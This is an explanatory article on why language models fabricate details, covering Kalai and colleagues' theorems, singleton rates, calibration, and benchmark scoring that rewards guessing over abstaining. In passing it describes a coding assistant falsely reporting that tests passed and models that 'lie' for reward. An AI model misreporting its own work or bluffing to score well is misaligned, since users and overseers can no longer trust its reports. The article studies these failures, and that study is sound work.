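# AI fabrication: why language models fill gaps with confident guesses, and how to check for it

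## What counts as fabrication?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Much of what they produce is correct, but an answer occasionally includes a detail that has no basis, such as a web address that never existed or the wrong birthday for someone, in the same tone as the correct parts. Researchers usually call this "hallucination". "Fabrication" is a narrower word for cases in which the detail is made up.

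On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. They report the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), whose lead author works at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and described it as a closed-end fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. A real expansion, shown in a diagram in the paper, is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Claude's answer doesn't fit the letters, since no word in it begins with B, and a privately held fund would not normally trade on a public exchange.

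Kalai and colleagues note that a reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context. ChatGPT's reply began with a caution that the meaning depends on context, but then gave a "common" meaning that was wrong. One question put to three products is too small a test to measure anything, but it is a useful example because most of the subject's basic vocabulary applies to it.

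### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models generate text by predicting the next word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece (a "token", usually a word or part of a word). The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The pick normally involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. After a question about PGGB, "PGGB stands for" is a very natural continuation, and a name naturally follows those words.

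Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the words that came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false; the model receives only examples of fluent language. It learns grammar and many facts this way, but also a statistical tendency to invent details that the text mentions rarely or never.

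Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape the model's behaviour. They give it examples of good answers, collect people's ratings of its output and reward the kinds of answer that score well. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers also do much of their work to reduce false answers at this stage.

Abstention means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more information. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate ones, errors and abstentions. The PGGB question produced three errors. A model can guess even when explicitly invited to abstain. In a 2025 preprint, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, the researchers asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with the date if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15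 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Calibration is agreement between the probability a model states or implies and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the common comparison with a weather forecaster. If she is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration differs from knowledge, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day passes this test but is little help in planning for a particular day. Nobody can judge calibration from a single question, because it concerns how often answers of a given confidence are right over many questions. The PGGB replies do show, however, that a confident tone alone gave the reader no warning of error.

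### Fabrication and its neighbours

A fabrication is a specific detail that a model presents as fact without support from its training or from the material it has when it answers, such as the user's question, attached documents, or search results. Vague generalities and guesses labeled as guesses do not count.

Several other kinds of wrong answer look the same on the screen and have different causes.

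An outdated fact was once correct. A model may name a company's former chief executive because its training text predates the change. That text supported the claim, and a newer source will correct it.

In a reasoning slip, the model has the information it needs but processes it incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues give the example "There are 3 Ls in SPELL". The model has the word, but it processes text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters harder.

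A copied falsehood repeats an error from the training text or from a web page that the model consulted. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put common misconceptions in this category because the model has learned the error and consistently gives the same wrong answer. A fabrication can later become a copied falsehood. If somebody publishes an invented reference and a later model learns it from that publication, the later model is copying, although the cited paper still does not exist.

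A lie requires a speaker who thinks a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. People dispute whether a program can meet that description, and Farquhar and colleagues put the word in quotation marks when they describe a model that "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Lies still differ from fabrications in practice, because only a lie conceals a correct answer that the system could have given.

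OpenAI observes that a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Under the definition, a correct guess of this kind is just as unsupported as a wrong one. But graders compare answers with the truth, so studies count only the wrong guesses. Fabrication, counted this way, is one part of the wider class of hallucinations.

### Three forms

Sometimes a language model invents something that doesn't exist at all, such as a paper cited with a plausible title, journal, volume and page range. This is the easiest form of fabrication to expose, because a reader who searches for the paper won't find it.

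A real object with invented parts is a more awkward case. For example, a citation may give the correct title and journal of a real paper but add two co-authors who had nothing to do with it. A reader who searches for the title will find the paper and may look no further. The citation would pass an existence check, which tests only whether the cited thing exists. To catch the false names, somebody has to open the paper and compare the author list name by name. OpenAI reports a case of the same type, in which a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, which is real, and gave three different titles, all wrong.

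The remaining form is a false report of the system's own work. For example, a coding assistant says that it ran the tests and they all passed, when it ran none. The reader cannot check this in a library catalogue or search engine, and cannot rely on the assistant's own account, so they need an independent record of which commands ran. This is the form of fabrication closest to lying. If the system had test results that showed failures, "all passed" contradicts information it had, but if there were no results, the claim fills a gap. A reader who sees only the claim cannot tell which happened.

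### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The dispute over what to call this behavior matters because each term implies a cause, and people tend to design checks for the cause they assume.

A language model working from its training alone perceives nothing, and it generates false answers by the same process as true ones, so a check that looks only for unusual episodes will miss them. The word "hallucination" obscures this. In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, so applied to a language model it suggests a system that normally observes the world and briefly saw it wrongly, and that could be fixed by connecting it to good documents. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the metaphor needs care and criticise the use of the term for a vast array of unrelated failures, but they keep it because its wide adoption reflects a real phenomenon. They also trace its use in machine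 learning to the filling-in of ungrounded details, sometimes as a deliberate strategy, as when image software sharpens a blurred face by adding plausible features. That older technical sense is much closer to fabrication than the medical one.

"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders. Patients who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with false material, usually with confidence and without any wish to deceive. Gap-filling describes the PGGB replies well, but the term can mislead if it suggests that a model does something special only when it is wrong. The word is also used more broadly, to mean roughly what others call hallucination. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses it for false or erroneous content in general when a system presents it confidently, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies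 Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" much more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct mutant form of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions. Asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, linked it on different attempts to cell growth signalling, the cell's internal skeleton, the exchange of genetic material during the formation of sex cells, and the breakdown of fats. Only the last is close to the reference answer, which is that STARD10 transfers lipids.

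This narrow definition suggests a check, which is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. This is a sensible test for arbitrary errors, and the checker doesn't need to know the right answer. It will not catch a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly, because the model will repeat it every time, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee factuality. It will also miss an invention that stays the same across answers. A 2026 paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, treats "fabrication" in short question-answering as another name for confabulation, recognisable by answers that conflict on repetition. The definition of fabrication given above does not require the answers to conflict. If a model attaches the same false co-author to a paper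 ten times out of ten, that is still fabrication, but a team that treats the two words as synonyms may take the ten matching answers as confirmation.

Another candidate term is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a technical meaning in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and need not say anything false. The blog post takes its title from a 2024 article in which three researchers at the University of Glasgow applied the idea to chatbots. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind but more tentative about the hard kind, because it depends on granting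 a program something like intentions.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, raises two objections to calling a chatbot's output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. The first is that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot doesn't. Indifference to truth is not enough to justify the charge, since an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, and we don't accuse him of bullshitting. The second objection, which matters more for checking, is that a system without understanding can still track the truth indirectly, as a compass helps a traveller find geographic north while responding only to the Earth's magnetic field. After the words "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word, "Juliet", is also the true one. Routledge says that how well this works depends on the training data and later tuning.

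He seems to be right about that, and the compass is a better comparison than it first appears. A compass works well across most of the globe but becomes erratic near the magnetic pole, and a traveller can't tell from the needle that this has happened. Someone who fully accepts the Glasgow account has reason to check every claim with equal suspicion, since true and false answers come from the same process, which operates without regard to truth. On Routledge's account, reliability varies with the subject, so a checker with limited time can concentrate on subjects where the model is likely to be weak. Neither account gives any reason to trust an answer because it sounds confident.

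The term "fabrication" is useful because a checker can apply it to a detail without deciding whether the model misperceived, misremembered or did not care. The checker looks at whether the evidence that should support the detail exists, such as the paper's title page or the log of the test run.

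## Why does a model write a detail it does not know?

Pretraining makes a model good at imitating text that is full of specific details, such as the dates of birth in obituaries and the page numbers in reference lists. A model can learn from fairly few examples that a date follows the words "was born on", but it can learn a particular person's birthday only if the text contains it. A model that imitates the text well will still write a date for a person the text never mentions.

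Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang turned this intuition into a set of theorems, first in OpenAI's 2025 preprint and then in the 2026 Nature paper. They set out to show that a model will produce false statements even if everything in its training text is true. This can't hold for every model, because a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites a random training document. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards, so the theorems have to connect errors with predicting well.

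### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that is easier than writing. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, a program has to decide whether a text is valid. Half of the test texts are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random errors.

Any language model can do this job without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then ties the model's errors as a writer to its errors as a judge:

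err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following.

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid test texts that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors, counting only plausible texts and leaving out gibberish.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

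Suppose, for example, that a model has learned nothing about a woman's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

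The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the false texts it accepts. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true texts that it rejects. Some share of real text falls below the threshold, all of it true, and a well-calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output there. Little of that output can go to true texts, since there are only |V| of them and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest has to go to false texts. The factor of two appears again because true texts are only half of the test. Adding the two parts gives the theorem, where |V|/|E| allows for the output below the threshold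 that goes to true texts and δ allows for imperfect calibration.

The argument then depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60% of the model's output but only 50% of real text. Scaling all their probabilities down a little would make the model a better predictor and lower its loss, the penalty that pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope under this kind of rescaling. If the slope isn't zero, a simple rescaling could still lower the loss. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems safe for large models.

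OpenAI also reprints graphs that offer some direct evidence. They show that on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's confidence closely matches how often it is right, and that the match is worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The graphs support the assumption but don't establish it, because a test with four options is much narrower than everything a model might write.

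The theorem concerns the probabilities of whole texts, so it would apply equally to a system that produced each answer in one go. For this reason, OpenAI rejects the popular view that writing one word at a time is the basic cause of invented details. On that view, a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has no honest way to finish the sentence.

### Facts without a pattern

Theorem 1 turns the question into which subjects make it hard for a classifier to tell true statements from false ones. Birthdays are about as hard as possible, since nothing about a person reveals the date. The theorists used an idea from Alan Turing to quantify such cases.

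Turing wanted to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose someone records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear in the notes only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species, which statisticians call the "missing mass", is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. To see why, imagine that any one of the 1,000 sightings had come last. It would have been a new species exactly when that species appears nowhere else in the notes. The share of one-off sightings is therefore a fair guide to how often the next sighting will be new. The estimate works for any population, and Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that, with 100 million observations, it is within about 0.0006 of the truth with 99% probability.

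Kalai and Vempala (2023) were the first to apply this to language models, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why, and a model that writes without a prompt. They reasoned that if half of all posts about lunch report something that appears only once in the training text, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes should be false. Their lower bound on the hallucination rate is the share of one-off facts, minus miscalibration and two terms that are usually small.

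Theorem 3 in the Nature paper extends this to models that answer questions and may abstain. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks independently of all the others. The training text consists of N examples, each with a question and either its correct answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. With |E| now standing for the number of wrong answers to each question, any training method produces a model for which, with at least 99% probability,

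err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and there is a calibrated method that achieves, again with at least 99% probability,

err ≤ sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

If a training set has 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's date, the singleton rate is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person, 2/|E| is about 0.005, and the term with the logarithm is about 0.015. For a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound is therefore 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 0.18. A well-calibrated pretrained model would get at least about 18% of its birthday questions wrong. The upper bound is about 0.20, so no one could prove a minimum error rate much above 20%.

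The bound is useful only with a lot of data. At the same singleton rate, it falls to about 0.08 with a million examples, and with ten thousand it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The singleton rate shows how often an unseen person will come up, as the one-off birds did for unseen species. It is not the share of once-mentioned people whose birthdays the model gets wrong. The method behind the upper bound memorises every date it has seen, even those it has seen only once, so all its errors concern people whose dates it has never seen. The 20% assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about obscure people will get a much higher share of wrong answers.

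Even a cleverer method can't do better on people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove this with what they call the "key trick". Nothing in the training text depends on the unseen birthdays, so one can imagine that the dates were drawn at random after training finished, in which case no classifier could beat a coin toss on them.

### Why it doesn't just say "I don't know"

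A program that repeats every birthday in its training text and says "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors, which is excellent for a user. This is consistent with the theorem because the program predicts text very badly. New text from the same source contains a date for an unseen person about 20% of the time, and the program gives those dates no probability because it always predicts "I don't know" there. Its δ is therefore about 0.20, which cancels the theorem's lower bound.

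Adding plenty of abstentions to the training text doesn't fix this. Theorem 3 already allows for them, and the calibrated method abstains on each question as often as the text does. A writer who says she doesn't know somebody's birthday is describing her own knowledge, which has little to do with which dates the model has seen. A model that imitates her learns when people like her say "I don't know", rather than when it lacks the answer itself.

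### Capitals, spelling and letters

National capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, since nobody could deduce that Australia's is Canberra. But every capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely make mistakes about capitals.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. It can tell "Greetings. How can I help?" from "Greatings. How kan eye help?" without having seen the first sentence before, because the same words and rules appear in many other sentences. The classifier's error rate on new sentences, err_iiv, is low, so Theorem 1 permits a low error rate in generated text as well. This is why a pretrained model can write an invented birthday in a correctly spelled sentence.

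Models also make mistakes when counting letters, but these come from processing text as tokens rather than individual letters. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts reliably, so a better method can fix this kind of error.

### How well the account holds up

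The theorems assume that the text contains no errors and states each fact in only one way. Real training text contains mistakes that a model can copy, and its varied wording makes it harder for the model to recognise two mentions of the same fact. The authors therefore expect actual error rates to be higher.

The calibration assumption is more limiting. It is reasonable for a pretrained model but not for a finished chatbot, because post-training deliberately changes the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The 18% in the example is therefore not a prediction for ChatGPT. It reflects a tendency that post-training has to correct, and scoring makes that harder.

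The best experimental test so far is by Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. "Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a fact that appears once. Miao and Kearns began with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled how often records repeated, then counted the false records the models generated. As the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

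The direction is as the theory predicts. The slope is half what the share of one-off facts (the singleton rate) alone would suggest, but the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which rose with that share. Miao and Kearns say the exact coefficients varied a good deal with the type of model and data, and they treat the formula as a guide instead of testing it strictly.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. Models trained on fewer one-off facts again hallucinated less. They also deliberately miscalibrated one model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, apparently because it became more likely to produce facts it had learned well. This is good evidence for the δ term, since the theory implies that worse calibration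 can reduce errors. But the theory doesn't explain why the same late repetition made hallucination worse in two versions of GPT-2, which improved by 8–10% only when the repetition came early.

These are also tiny models by current standards, and the facts were artificial. The journal lists the reviewers by initials and employer, and these match Kalai and Vempala, so the theory's authors reviewed the test of it. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication on a large model by people with no stake in the theory would be useful.

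The most questionable assumption is that unseen facts follow no pattern. In Kalai and Vempala's version, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this would make scientific discovery by a model practically impossible, since a discovery is a true statement that the training text doesn't contain. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then scored them on answers published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more one-off facts recovered more of the real answers.

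In their version of the theory, some unseen statements are "frontier" conjectures, which the training data make plausible but do not settle. If half of the frontier statements a model produces are true, it makes one discovery for each frontier falsehood. This seems a sensible amendment. The singleton rate indicates how much of a model's output goes beyond its training text, and how much of that is false depends on the subject. Some guesses in chemistry are good, but 364 in 365 guesses at a birthday are wrong.

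Kalai and Vempala's framework also has an odd definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the framework, observes that it has no notion of truth apart from the source of the documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Kalai and Vempala say that a separate notion of truth would complicate the notation without changing the results.

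### The awkward case of references

Facts that appear only once in the training data don't fully explain fabrication. Invented references are among the best-known fabrications, yet the singleton rate for publications should be low. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title turns up on personal pages, in CVs, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists.

Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason a model must invent titles. They suggested that limited capacity might be the cause, since the model's parameters have to store a great deal besides titles. Kalai and colleagues blame poor representation more generally, and write that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training text.

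Trigram models, an old kind of language model, show how a poor representation causes errors. They predict each word from only the two before it. For both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", those two words are "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, because the model can't use "She" or "He" to make the prediction. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that the error of the best classifier a family of models can provide sets a lower limit on the errors of every model in that family.

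The reply is logically sound, because Theorem 3 gives a minimum, and a minimum for one cause of error is compatible with any number of errors from other causes. But it doesn't fully explain invented references. The minimum depends on how well the best possible classifier would do, and Kalai and colleagues don't estimate this for references. Without that estimate, "poor representation" comes close to restating that the model gets references wrong. The explanation could still be tested by giving a model a database made solely from its own training text. If the problem is storage, this should remove most of the invented references, even though the database adds no new information. Kalai and Vempala mention this remedy and cite work on it.

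Two other causes probably contribute. First, users usually ask for a paper that supports a particular claim, and the training text may link that paper to the claim only once or never, even if it repeats the title often. Second, sometimes no such paper exists, and the request assumes something false. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. The theorems assume that questions come from the same source as the training text, so they don't cover requests like this.

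### Regular format, arbitrary content

A citation combines the two extremes of the theory. Its format is as regular as spelling, and a model sees it millions of times: surnames, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and a range of pages in which the second number is larger than the first. The content is largely arbitrary. No rule connects an article's subject with its volume number, and who wrote a given article is a matter of record.

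A model can therefore get the format of a citation right even when it has stored the details badly or never saw them. The details it invents will also fit together, because subject, surnames and journal are related to some extent in real citations. A made-up citation for a heart surgery paper will probably name a heart journal, and perhaps a real heart surgeon.

Miao and Kearns's film models show how a model can combine real details into a false record. Such a model generates each item based only on the previous one. Suppose a film record in its training data pairs an actor with a co-star who also appears in a second film. The model can start with that actor and co-star, then continue with the second film, its director and its year. Every pair of adjacent items occurs in the training data, but the first actor was never in the second film. Large models use far more context and make this kind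 of error less often, but an invented citation with a real author and a real journal has the same structure.

The format of a reference also leaves no place to express doubt. A scholar who can't remember a volume number looks it up or leaves the reference out, so published references almost never contain "volume unknown". A model that imitates such text will fill every slot. Kalai and Vempala similarly point out that writers in general rarely break off a sentence to admit they have no idea.

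Web addresses are an even clearer example. Suppose a news site ends each address with an eight-digit number and has published a million articles. A model that has learned this pattern but not the number of a particular article will produce an address that looks right. There are 100 million possible numbers, so if the model picks the digits at random, the address will lead to no article 99 times out of 100, and the remaining time it will almost certainly lead to the wrong one. The site name and the format of the address are what the model learned most easily, so getting them right is no evidence that the page exists.

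### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They assume that some computable function gives the one correct output for every possible input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from the function's on at least one input, however long it has trained.

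The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. It starts with a list of all the models, including every stage of each model's training, and a list of all the possible inputs. It then defines the "correct" output for the first input as something other than what the first model produces, the correct output for the second input as something other than what the second model produces, and so on down both lists. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many inputs.

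The mathematics is sound, but its relevance to fabrication is doubtful. The proof constructs its function only to contradict the models, and gives no reason to think people would ever want the answers that function defines. A model can also be wrong about infinitely many inputs without being wrong often, because there are infinitely many inputs and nearly all of them are strings nobody will ever type. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result but deny that it explains the trouble people have with language models in practice.

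The more basic objection is that Xu and colleagues' definition counts abstention as hallucination. OpenAI's preprint describes a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but under the definition it hallucinates every time it abstains, because "I don't know" isn't the one correct output. Most people would not call that hallucination, and it isn't fabrication as defined here, since an abstention presents no detail as fact. "I don't know" is a valid reply even to questions that no computer could answer in a reasonable time, such as a request to break a strong cipher.

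Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", although their paper's title suggests that it is. The preprint limits the claim of inevitability to base models, which have been through pretraining alone. The birthday program shows why, since a model can stop inventing dates once it stops predicting the text that contains them.

The program with the calculator avoids fabrication by refusing to discuss almost everything. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A chatbot that people want to use has to attempt many questions that are not in any database, so it needs a way to identify which of its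 answers are guesses and an incentive to withhold them.

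## Why does further training not teach it to say "I don't know"?

Post-training doesn't have to teach a model to imitate text, so it can reward "I don't know" wherever that is the best reply. In principle, it could turn a language model into something like the program that recites the birthdays it has seen and declines all other questions. Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but they argue that the problem persists because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

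### Guessing wins on an ordinary test

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know". Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which will rarely be right, therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any question, whatever the model believes about the answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. They assume that the number of possible replies is finite, and that the grader gives zero to every form of abstention and one point to at least one other reply. The model may not know which reply is right, but the chances of being right, added up over all the replies, come to at least one. At least one reply must therefore have a chance above zero. Giving that reply has a positive expected score, even if the model is only 0.1% sure of it, while abstaining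 scores zero.

OpenAI's preprint illustrates the result with two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates. Model B is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. B scores higher because some of its guesses are right and the wrong ones lose no points. Students bluff in written exams for the same reason, but they learn outside school that admitting uncertainty has value, while language models, according to the preprint, are always in "test-taking" mode.

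Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI reports that the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues then checked ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores a reply that admits uncertainty the same as a faulty patch. Some less prominent tests do reward admitting uncertainty. One bias test describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that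 nobody can tell.

This is good evidence that the tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much the tests have influenced developers. OpenAI says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because developers who use scores to choose their data, algorithms and finished models are more likely to end up with a model that guesses. That is plausible, but it is also a convenient explanation for a company that builds models. Developers can still train a more cautious model and accept a slightly lower score, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

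### What a wrong answer should cost

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. To get the best expected score, a model should answer when p exceeds t and otherwise abstain.

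The table shows what this means for a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The guess is worth making at the two lower penalties but not at the two higher ones, where abstaining and scoring zero is better.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. If t is 0.75, a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6, so abstaining is again better. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because it is easier to understand.

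Choosing L is the hard part. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but they attach no numbers. If the grader applies an unstated penalty, the model has no basis for deciding whether to give an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions.

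### The open-rubric experiment

To test the proposal, they took a simple technique for reducing hallucination and asked which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt it. With this technique, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. The user gets the first answer if they are, and "I don't know" if they aren't.

The technique was tested in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the average score without the technique, then with it.

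| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. But errors fell much further. With L at 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the difference between the first two columns of scores is the error rate. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from 28% of questions to 9%, and its abstentions rose from about 1% to 30%. Grok 4 gave 13 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

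The "not stated" column complicates the case for open rubrics, because the technique already raises scores when the grader deducts a point for errors without telling the model. Most of the incentive to adopt the technique therefore comes from the penalty itself. Stating the rubric does help the models adjust. Without the technique, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the penalty.

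The procedure was different at L = 0. The rubric called for guessing, so each model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The small gains there show that a second attempt helps a little, not that a developer can add abstentions without losing accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the technique, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be correct. The models did respond to the instructions, abstaining more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they still answered too often. The technique improved their scores at these penalties too.

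Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison of OpenAI's two small models. With no rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When each question included a rule that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

Very few of GPT-5-mini's refusals withheld a right answer, although its 63% refusal rate looks terrible. When told to guess, it attempted an additional 62% or so of the questions. This added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. By the threshold rule, it was correct to decline those questions if the penalty for a wrong answer was above about 0.1.

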